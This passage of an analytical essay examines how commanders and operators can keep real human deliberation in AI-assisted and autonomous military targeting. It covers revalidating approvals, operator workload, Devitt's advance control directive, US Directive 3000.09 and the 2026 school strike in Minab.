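A sound approval can become wrong if the scene changes, for example when a truck carrying rockets drives away or a family car pulls up beside it. The operator may also learn something new about an unchanged scene. If a second camera shows that the supposed rockets are irrigation pipes, the truck was never a lawful target, though approving it may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

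Old data can hide a change that happened long before anyone considered an attack. Suppose a clinic moved into a disused barracks six years ago and nobody corrected the record. Software that compares today's picture with yesterday's will report no change, because the building was a clinic on both days. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the current picture with the one the record was based on, or determine again what the building is.

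A record also becomes less reliable as it ages, even when no new information arrives. If 3 percent of a country's military buildings were converted to other uses each year (a figure invented for illustration), a one-year-old record would have a 3 percent chance of being wrong, and a ten-year-old record would have a chance of about 26 percent.

### Changes that operators miss

People often fail to notice a large change in a scene if their attention was elsewhere when it happened, an effect called change blindness. DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, tested for it on a combat display of eight objects. They modelled the task on the work of naval command staff, who search the display, assess the situation, talk to colleagues and operate controls at the same time. On nearly a third of the trials, participants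 needed two or more attempts to pick out the object that had changed. Some who picked it out on the first attempt may have guessed, since a random guess among eight objects is right one time in eight. If participants guessed at random whenever they missed the change, they missed it on about 38 percent of trials.

Changes are harder to notice when several happen together. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, participants monitored a military map for icons that appeared or disappeared. They detected 79.6 percent of changes that happened alone and 69.3 percent of those that happened with two others. When three changes happened at once, they detected all three only 37 percent of the time. They also noticed appearances more readily than disappearances. This is a problem in targeting because a departure can remove the whole reason for an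 attack. If fighters leave a house where a family still lives, attacking it would no longer bring the military advantage but would still be expected to harm civilians.

Designers can list changes so that operators do not have to spot them. Researchers built such a display, called CHEX (Change History Explicit), for a naval task in which people monitored a busy airspace. Software detected changes and logged them in a table that users could rearrange and that linked to the map. The researchers compared the table with other aids, including visual alerts and an instant replay, and the results strongly favoured the table, both during monitoring and after an interruption. The replay may have helped less because users still had to spot the changes themselves.

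The benefit may depend on how much else there is to read, since a list of changes slowed people's return to work in the simulation of maritime decisions. A targeting display could keep the list short by showing only changes around the target since the approval, with those that affect the reasons for the attack at the top.

### Changes that operators explain away

An operator who notices a change may still carry on with the attack. Aviation researchers call this plan continuation, as when pilots keep to a planned landing although the weather has worsened. Abandoning a plan has immediate drawbacks, such as a wasted flight or a disappointed commander, while each sign against the plan may look minor. If one more person enters a building every ten minutes, no single arrival seems to call for a new decision, but after an hour there are six more people inside than the commander expected.

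Being responsible for a decision can make people more likely to persist with it. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as executives dividing research money in an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions to fund, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. When the chosen division then did badly, students who had picked it gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. The other groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million on average. The students were not deciding whether to call off an attack, and persisting was not clearly a mistake, because more money can sometimes rescue a failing business. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the person who approved a target is the best person to reconsider it.

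People can also read new evidence as support for what they already believe. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 24 student supporters and 24 student opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and after reading both, students on average reported holding their original view more strongly. These students had firm opinions before the experiment, whereas an operator may have formed a view of a truck only minutes ago. However, the crew of the *Vincennes* also had only minutes, and some of them reported that a climbing airliner was descending.

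A few misread details can make an operator much too confident. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a building is military, then sees three details, such as a van leaving in a hurry, that are equally likely at a military or a civilian building. The estimate should stay at 60 percent. If the operator treats each detail as twice as likely at a military building, the estimate rises to 92 percent.

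### Revalidation from approval to abort

Revalidation guards against these errors by defining in advance what would be a reason to stop. It begins at approval, when the operator or commander records each reason for the attack separately, because one may stop being true while the others still hold. Each reason needs to be specific enough to check later, such as "fighters assemble drones on the ground floor" rather than "military site."

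The operator then gives each reason an expiry time, a condition that would cancel it, or both. Writing the condition down beforehand makes it harder to explain away when it is met. For example, an operator who has written "reopen if anyone enters" cannot so easily dismiss someone who enters as probably a fighter.

People or software then monitor the conditions. When a condition occurs or a reason expires, the decision reopens and the approval should lapse, so that the attack does not go ahead until someone renews the approval. A warning alone would have the weaknesses of a veto, because the attack would still proceed unless somebody objected. Staw's result suggests that someone who did not make the first decision should decide whether to renew, and should judge the current evidence before seeing the earlier conclusion. This arrangement would need its own test with targeting staff.

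The operator also needs to be able to abort the strike. This should take a single action, without a superior's permission or the steps that slow an approval. The weapon also needs a safe place to come down, because a missile diverted from its target must still land somewhere.

Suppose that at 18:00 a commander approves an attack on a warehouse at the edge of a town, with impact planned for 02:00.

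| Reason for approval | Evidence and its age at 18:00 | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters assemble drones on the ground floor | Photographs of parts arriving, 9 days old | No newer sign of the work by 22:00, or signs that the fighters have moved out |
| Nobody is inside at night | Video of the last three nights, 13 hours old | Anyone enters after 22:00, or the camera loses sight of the doors |
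| The house next door is empty | Satellite image, 40 days old | No fresh check by 22:00, or any sign that someone lives there |
| The enemy will use the drones tomorrow | Intercepted order, 6 hours old | The enemy cancels the order or moves the drones |

Suppose the fresh checks are satisfactory, but at 23:30 lights come on in the house next door. Nothing has changed at the warehouse, so a display that covered only the target might not show the lights. But the third reason no longer holds, so the approval lapses and the commander has to judge proportionality again. The commander could wait, use a smaller warhead or cancel the attack. A lorry that drives past at midnight affects none of the reasons, so it should not reopen the decision.

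Suppose instead that every reason holds and the missile leaves at 01:42, 18 minutes before impact. Until 01:58 it accepts an abort command, which would divert it to an empty field that the planners have chosen. If a family arrives, the operator needs 90 seconds to recognise them and 60 seconds to decide, and the command takes 30 seconds to reach the missile. The operator therefore cannot save a family that comes into view after 01:55, although the missile accepts commands for three more minutes. A countdown on the screen should run to 01:55, because a countdown to impact would make the operator think there was more time.

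When ordering the launch, the commander has to accept the risk that a vehicle will arrive in the last five minutes. If vehicles arrive at random about once every ten hours, that risk is about 0.8 percent. With a missile that cannot receive commands, the operator would have to see the vehicle by 01:39 to stop the launch, and the chance of a later arrival would be about 3.4 percent.

### The strike on the school in Minab

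Commanders never saw an analyst's note about the site before a US strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, while school was in session. The provincial governor put the time at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

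Counts of the dead differ. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites an investigation by Drop Site News that counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, 182 in total. But Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that state media put the total at 168, and notes that there is no final count.

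The school had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Satellite images show a single compound in 2013. By 2016, they show a fence between the base and the school, and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

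President Trump at first blamed Iran. In March, Hürriyet Daily News cited an official and a second person briefed on the findings of a preliminary US military inquiry, reporting that US forces had likely hit the school because of outdated intelligence. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, attributes the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. It also describes video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the adjacent base that day, and missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk.

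The age of the imagery may not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, about three years after the fence became visible, so someone comparing it with the record could have noticed the fence. The analyst did flag changes at the site in 2019. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

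The military's targeting software also had a form of expiry warning. Aydogan summarises the account of CNN's sources, who said that alerts flagged records that needed rechecking and that commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, and had not reached many of the fixed ones. Straight Arrow News reports that two sources told CNN the decision to go ahead contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied CNN's account.

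Analysts had some reason to start with mobile targets, whose records go out of date fastest. But commanders would have lost less by postponing attacks on unchecked buildings than by postponing attacks on launchers. If targets had come off the approved list when their records expired, someone would have had to renew them before a strike. Hurried commanders might still have renewed hundreds of targets at once, so a force would also need to limit bulk renewals.

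Monitoring for changes after approval would probably not have helped, because the school had been there for years. Inspecting the compound again might have helped, especially on a school morning. A UN fact-finding mission described the school as a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

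The mission concluded in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It considered the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target worse than negligence, because in its view the US knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Gulf News reports that the US rejects the mission's findings.

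The mission also found that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. If the mission is right, the attack may have depended on both this intelligence and the old database record. The two needed different kinds of checks, because a person's whereabouts can change within hours.

AI's role in the strike remains unclear. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, declined to comment on this in March. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude model, as part of the Maven Smart System, suggested targets on the first day of the war, but that does not show it suggested this one. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Former military leaders told Semafor that the compound had probably been on a target list that the US compiled over decades, and that human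 reviewers would have checked the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

A later Straits Times article, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, cites a Bloomberg News investigation that says Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its report, which officials described as all but complete for several months. The one-sentence summary of the findings leaves the AI's role unclear. The AI might have proposed the compound as a target, summarised its record or replaced a check that a person used to make. In each case, it could have repeated the old classification if it had no newer data.

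It is also unclear what the human reviewers saw. If they did look at the compound in the last two days, they left a school on the list. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Reviewers who see only the old record can do little more than confirm that the target matches it.

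### Blind cameras, lost links and repeated reopening

Revalidation can respond only to changes that a person or machine detects. A camera above the warehouse cannot show people in its basement, and three nights of video will not show a caretaker who never goes outside after dark. A system should therefore treat a blocked view as a failed condition, as the invented approval does for the warehouse doors, even though cloud or smoke will then sometimes stop a lawful attack.

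Communications can also fail after launch, especially if the enemy jams them. If the missile diverts whenever it loses its link, jamming will protect the target. If it continues, nobody can stop it when the family arrives. Commanders can choose between these two responses for each target before launch. Diverting from the warehouse may waste one missile and delay the strike by a day, but diverting from a launcher that is about to fire on a city could lead to many deaths.

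Every reopened decision also takes an operator's time. Suppose a force has 50 approved targets, each with four reasons for approval, so that 200 conditions must be monitored. If each condition triggers a needless review once every ten hours, operators will have 20 of these reviews an hour. At three minutes each, they would take up all of one person's time. Operators may then start renewing approvals out of habit, just as they learn to ignore false alarms. An enemy who guessed the conditions could also trigger reviews deliberately, for example by repeatedly sending cars to a target.

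A force can cut this load by removing conditions that would not change the decision. It can also approve targets closer to the time of attack, so fewer approvals are open at once and the evidence has less time to age. But later approval moves more of the checking into the hours when operators are busiest.

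## Workload, time available and deciding in advance

An operator can check a target carefully only if other work leaves enough time. A force can free up that time by giving each operator fewer systems to supervise, employing more operators, or handing some tasks to software. It can also move part of the deliberation to the days before an attack, when no immediate answer is needed.

### How many systems one operator can supervise

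Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots or vehicles that one person can supervise effectively. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed the measure for robots on the ground. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give the formula as

FO = NT / IT + 1

FO is the fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle. NT is the neglect time, how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. IT is the interaction time, the average time the operator needs to put a vehicle back on course. If a drone can fly unattended for nine minutes and each interaction takes one minute, the operator can deal with nine other drones before returning to the first, so the fan-out is ten.

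This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs attention. Mitchell and colleagues therefore add the time that vehicles spend waiting, which they divide into three parts. A vehicle may wait while the operator works out what to do with it (WTI), while the operator is busy with another vehicle (WTQ), or because the operator has not realised that it needs anything (WTSA). The interaction time already includes the first part, so only the other two lengthen the denominator:

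FO = NT / (IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

If each drone in the example waits half a minute in the queue and another minute and a half because nobody has noticed its problem, the fan-out drops from ten to four.

The formula does not measure how well the operator thinks. Halving the interaction time to 30 seconds raises the first estimate from ten drones to 19, whether the operator is faster because the display is clearer or because they have stopped looking for civilians. The interaction time also depends heavily on the task. If a drone needs a new route, one minute may be enough. If it has found a possible target that takes 15 minutes to review, and the other drones can fly unattended for only nine minutes, one operator cannot properly supervise even two drones.

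Experiments have produced different limits for this reason. Cummings and Guerlain also tested how many Tomahawk missiles one person could manage in flight, and later accounts put the limit at 12 (Mitchell and colleagues) or 16 (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*). These missiles steer themselves, so the operator only had to decide where to send them, but participants short of time often redirected a missile that was good enough when a better one was available. By contrast, each Predator drone in the early 2000s needed a crew of three.

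### What keeps the vehicles waiting

Mitchell and colleagues tested their account of waiting on 12 people, most of them Air Force officers or officer cadets. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a list of targets on schedule. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes to the plan and one with 13.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of three and gave each group a different kind of help. The first group had the schedule in tables, and the second had it as a coloured timeline. The third group's timeline also included warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions about which target to delay. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

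In the busier session, the third group did worst, although its software was supposed to prevent overload. Participants who could see upcoming problems tried to perfect the whole schedule and neglected the drones that needed immediate attention. Some kept asking headquarters for a delay until the last moment. Those who had only tables dealt with one problem at a time and performed about average. The fourth group scored highest and its drones waited least, but its members answered questions from headquarters as slowly as the people with tables, so automatic firing did not seem to free much of their attention.

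During each session, headquarters removed some targets from the list and announced this with a red message and a sound. Participants attacked a removed target once in the quieter session and seven times in the busier one, a significant difference (p = 0.034). Each person nominally had two opportunities for this error in the quieter session and three in the busier one, so the error rates were roughly 4 and 19 percent. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of these errors, although the report's summary attributes more of them to automatic firing. The people with tables also made more of them than the two middle groups. With only three people in each group, the experiment was very unlikely to settle whether automatic firing leads to more of these errors.

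Most of the waiting occurred because operators did not realise that a drone needed them. This accounted for 63 percent of waiting time in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one, while queues accounted for 5 and 11 percent. Participants whose drones waited longest for this reason also had the lowest scores (r = −0.89). Part of this correlation is to be expected, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting time. But if most delays begin with something the operator has not noticed, faster controls will not remove them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the need to stay aware of events limits how many vehicles anyone can supervise.

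They also describe two studies by Ruff and colleagues that compared consent with veto. In the first, people supervising up to four drones performed best when the computer needed their consent to act. The second found no difference between consent and veto, apparently because participants given a veto seldom used it as intended. They usually carried out the announced action themselves before the timer ran out. Shortening the veto window raised their workload and worsened their performance.

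### How many people a thousand reviews require

The same arithmetic applies to a staff reviewing targets. In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One review station working without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. If each target needs 15 minutes, the reviews take 250 person-hours, or about 21 people each working one 12-hour shift, provided nobody pauses and each reviewer always has another target ready.

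Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that operators should spend no more than 70 percent of their time interacting with the system. At that limit, the force needs about 30 people, or about 60 if a second person judges every target independently.

With the nine extra people, everyone is idle for almost a third of the shift on average. The staff need this spare time to clear the backlogs that form when several targets arrive together or some take longer to review. The table shows what happens to a single reviewer if reviews average 15 minutes, arrivals are random and review times vary widely.

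| Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait before a review starts | Time to clear one extra hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| 70% | 35 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes | 10 hours |
| 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes | 20 hours |

Waits are shorter when a team shares one queue, but they rise in the same way. With 15 of the 30 people on duty at any time, a target in the invented case waits about half a minute on average. With 11 on duty, they are busy 95 percent of the time and the average wait is about 21 minutes. With 10, the backlog grows as long as targets keep coming. The evidence ages while targets wait, and some of it may expire before anyone looks at it.

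A hard-pressed team will probably shorten its reviews. If the 11 people cut each review from 15 minutes to ten, they are busy only 63 percent of the time and the queue almost disappears. A commander watching the length of the queue would see an improvement, although each target gets a third less review time. A force should therefore record how long reviews take as well as how many it completes.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

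The figure of 1,000 targets a day is close to a real one. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Senior officials said Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

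The pace then slowed. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites US Central Command for a total of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same total after one month, or about 430 a day. Both averages are within the CSIS range.

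Maven saves time at several stages. According to CSIS, computer vision marks possible targets in drone or satellite images. A user can then select one, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack on the same screen. A Pentagon official said that people used to do this work across eight or nine systems, moving detections from one to the next. Much of that work was tedious, and the retired colonel who first ran Project Maven recalled that 97 percent of the time was spent gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. But each transfer also gave someone a chance to notice an error, such as that the target was a school.

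Each force decides how to use the time that software saves. If software finds targets ten times faster and the same number of people review them all, the time to review each target falls from 15 minutes to 90 seconds. Speed can also protect aircrews without rushing a decision to attack. The Washington Institute reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

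The number of strikes per day does not measure how long anyone spent on each target. Staff can study a target for weeks before a war and strike it in the first hour. The school in Minab, for example, had probably been on a target list long before the war. Early preparation can give people time to deliberate, but the facts may be out of date by the time of the strike. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted (O'Connor). Targets found during the fighting have more recent evidence but less time for review, so an average over both kinds would hide the difference.

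Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small". He may be right, but he gave no figures, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed (Al-Monitor). To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed targets, how long they took and how many targets they rejected.

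The pace alone did not rule out careful review. Reviewing 340 targets a day for 15 minutes each would take about 11 people, under the same assumptions as before. Spending an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken about 120 people, far fewer than the 2,000 who did this work in 2003, before Maven. Reviewers need particular skills and access to secret intelligence, so a force cannot hire them quickly, but it can decide to keep some of the people that the software would otherwise replace.

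Such a calculation should also include the work that follows an attack. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine made the decision. If the same people assess the results and review the next targets, they will drop the assessments first on a busy day.

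### Handing over tasks as the load rises

Adaptive automation gives the machine more to do when the operator is busy and returns the work when the workload falls. The system may respond to the number of objects on the screen, slower reactions or bodily signs of strain. Mitchell and colleagues describe a test by Wilson and Russell in which these bodily signs triggered help for people identifying targets for an armed drone. Participants hit more targets and missed fewer chances to release a weapon.

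The automation helped by slowing the drone down, which gave people more time and left the judgment with them. For supporting deliberation, this is about the best form adaptive automation could take. Mitchell and colleagues object that many missions have fixed deadlines and cannot slow down. There may be time to slow down when the target is a parked truck, but not when a missile is approaching a ship.

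When ten aircraft approach a ship at once, software could take over the air-defence officer's routine warnings, start classifying the aircraft, or begin firing unless the officer objects, rather than waiting for approval. The last change would remove much of the officer's control when the picture is most crowded and a mistake is most likely. Cowen and Williams instead recommend reducing automation as conditions deteriorate.

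Neither rule is right in every case. Handing identification to the software might have saved the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, if Kahn and colleagues are right that the ship's system had identified it correctly. It would have made matters worse with the Patriot, whose software had misidentified its target. The choice depends on whether the software is still reliable in the conditions that overload the operator, which are often unusual for the software too.

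Taking work back from the automation is also difficult. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on diagnosing faults in which participants with the most automation performed worse when they had to return to doing the task by hand. An operator on a ship would also have to remember which tasks were theirs at that moment. An enemy who learned what triggered the handover could cause it with cheap decoys.

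A safer arrangement would automate other tasks, such as planning routes and sending reports, and keep the default for attacks fixed unless a commander explicitly ordered a change. If the officer still had too many targets to judge, the system could pass some to another person or, where waiting is not dangerous, put them on hold.

### Limits set before an attack

People can make some decisions before the pressure begins. Before switching on a weapon that selects its own targets, a commander can limit where and for how long it operates, what it attacks and how many times.

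| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks in places that nobody has checked | Civilians enter the area |
| Duration | Attacks long after the last check | The scene changes within minutes |
| Type of target | Attacks on things outside the category | A civilian object resembles the target |
| Number of attacks | Repetition of the same mistake | The first attack is the mistake |

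The first two limits can have a large effect together. In another invented case, a weapon searches for rocket carriers and mistakes 5 percent of civilian trucks for them. On average, one civilian truck enters each square kilometre every two hours. If the weapon searches 20 square kilometres for six hours, it will meet about 60 civilian trucks and mistake three of them for targets. If it searches two square kilometres for half an hour, it will meet half a truck on average and make such a mistake about once in 40 missions, even without better software or an attentive operator.

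The weapon is also less likely to find a real rocket carrier in a small area, so the force needs to know roughly where to look. Tight limits therefore move the work from the operator to the intelligence staff, who usually have more time.

### Devitt's advance control directive

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes recording many such decisions in an "advance control directive", which would state what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive stating which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide.

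The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out and the law that applies. It would also set out the commander's aims and attitude to risk, who is responsible for each function, and which records the system must keep. It should cover failures to act as well. Devitt gives the example of an uncrewed vessel that comes across people stranded at sea and could help them, but would reveal its position by doing so.

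The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, mostly through simulation. The simulation would slow down fast systems, such as those that counter cyberattacks, so that people could consider each decision. It would also speed up slow systems, such as a submarine drone that takes months to cross an ocean, to hold people's attention. Devitt also wants a test of whether the commander was properly informed, because consent based on partial or misleading information should be no more valid in war than in a hospital.

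Advance care directives have helped some patients, but she cites extensive evidence that they do not lead to the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what actually happens. She responds that designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that the machine will not later alter what was agreed.

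The comparison has two further weaknesses. A care directive guides doctors and relatives who are present and can see if the patient's situation differs from the one it describes, but an advance control directive takes effect when no such person can step in. The patient also accepts risks to their own body, whereas the commander accepts risks on behalf of people who have not agreed to them. Devitt answers a related objection by saying that commanders risk punishment and lasting moral distress, but that does not help the people exposed to the weapon.

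A simulation also cannot cover every situation. Ten facts that may each be true or false, such as whether a radar is transmitting or a bus is nearby, give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Planners have to leave out most of these, usually the ones they did not think of. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led British forces to disaster, although the soldiers there could at least abandon it.

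Proportionality is especially hard to decide in advance, because the military advantage of an attack and the harm it would cause can both change. On Monday, a radar may protect an air base that the force needs to attack. By Thursday, the base may have surrendered and a field hospital may have opened beside the radar. A directive that permits attacks on any transmitting radar in the valley would still permit an attack on this one. It could require the weapon to hold fire in any situation the directive does not cover, but the weapon would first have to recognise such a situation, which the Patriot failed to do with the Tornado.

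Devitt claims that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it. She does not claim that directives make every autonomous weapon acceptable. Setting out the justification is a sound minimum, and it may be enough for a limited task in a place without civilians.

### Replacing control with command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing the concept of meaningful human control. They argue that control implies machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail, and that the person's role shifts from control to command as machines become more capable. Their model is mission command, a practice with Prussian roots that NATO has adopted. The commander states the purpose, acceptable risk and desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

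The proposal and Devitt's paper share a title but lead to different kinds of orders. Devitt expects orders to machines to be more detailed than orders to people, with many branches and conditions, because a machine cannot fill gaps. Mission command deliberately leaves gaps for a trusted subordinate to fill. A sergeant told to stop vehicles on a road will recognise a funeral procession even if the order does not mention funerals. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate machines as only partly able to meet several principles of mission command, including mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative.

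Their criticism of control has some merit. An operator who supervises a hundred fast machines and cannot follow any of them is only nominally in control, and will probably take the blame when something goes wrong. Holding the commander who had time to think and chose to deploy the machines responsible is fairer, and probably safer. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have also moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

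But taking responsibility for a deployment is different from deliberating about an attack. A commander can sign a careful order and accept responsibility for everything that follows without knowing about the family in the farmyard. Sharkey's conditions would still not be met, because nobody would be aware of that target or able to react to a change. Command could meet them if the order required the machine to refer to a person before each attack on anything near civilians. Which decisions the machine must refer to a person then matters more than which of the two terms is used.

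### When only seconds remain

Missile defence leaves operators little time to deliberate. A hypothetical missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second will arrive in 83 seconds. If the ship's system needs ten seconds to establish a track and must launch an interceptor at least 15 seconds before impact, the crew have 58 seconds to decide. Six such missiles arriving together leave fewer than ten seconds for each. A single missile flying at 900 metres a second leaves about three seconds, which is too short for anyone to deliberate.

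The crew can still deliberate beforehand about when to use the automatic mode. They can restrict it to one sector and to objects above a certain speed, find out which airliners will pass and when, and agree on what would make them switch it off. Quiet hours are useful for this. Rehearsing the decision in a slowed-down simulation, as Devitt suggests, could show the crew where their rules would let the weapon hit a friendly aircraft.

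During the attack, one officer could watch whether the conditions for automatic fire still hold instead of judging individual missiles. That officer would have two or three questions to answer, such as whether an aircraft has entered the sector and whether the raid is over, and a single control to stop the firing. This is a much smaller task than vetoing each engagement, and a person might manage it in the time available. It also lets the officer revalidate the decision to use automatic fire. The Patriot crews in Iraq needed someone with this task and the authority to change the mode.

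## What the rules require, and how deliberation is trained and tested

An officer who is supposed to stop automatic fire when conditions change needs a control that works and training in when to use it. Whether a force provides both depends partly on rules that governments write in peacetime. Most of these rules require some form of human judgment, but few specify how to check that anyone exercised it.

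### The American directive

Some of the most detailed public rules are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the directive sets no minimum time for this judgment.

The requirements for the interface are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for instance because it shows which actions they must take and which the system will take. It must also give them feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface that made this division of work clear might have saved the US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, because the Patriot crew would have known that readying the launchers in automatic mode meant firing. But these requirements concern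 the system's state, so a screen could meet all of them and still label the truck beside the farm building a rocket carrier without giving a reason.

Another clause requires designers to use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand, audit and explain. In annotations to the directive, Scharre (2023) notes that this wording was new and connects it with deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. The clause would help operators if they count as relevant personnel. Otherwise, a force might comply by having an engineer who can explain a mistake afterwards.

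The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Together, tests and training must give enough confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask the operator before continuing. This requirement works somewhat like an expiry time on an approval. The armed services must watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests, which partly answers Schwarz's concern about frequent software updates. But the stated aim is to prevent unintended attacks and interference, and a weapon could pass the tests even if its operators no longer understood it.

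The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use. It exempts some defensive systems that an operator supervises, including those that protect bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the intended targets are equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify for this exemption, although it shot down the F/A-18.

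The directive has a larger gap for software that only recommends targets. It covers only weapons, so a decision-support system may fall outside it even if operators approve nearly everything the system proposes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this, the directive's testing and interface requirements would apply to the software that most influences the operator's judgment.

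On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to complete an update within 90 days and required annual reviews afterwards. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions without rewriting them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points to the lack of specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 text leaves guidance on testing AI to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

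### How firmly the rules bind

An expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. Statute currently makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026).

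Three members of the House of Representatives proposed such a limit in July 2026. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), their bill would require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon and would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) presents the bill as creating a clear legal duty to keep human judgment in these decisions.

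The verification rule is the more useful half because it requires evidence as well as a person. It could have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship, whose central claim came from a chatbot. It would have done less to protect the school in Minab, where the error was in a database entry that people had failed to correct. A commander who compared an AI's proposal with that entry would have found that they matched. A verification rule therefore also needs to specify how recent the other source must be and require that the AI did not use it.

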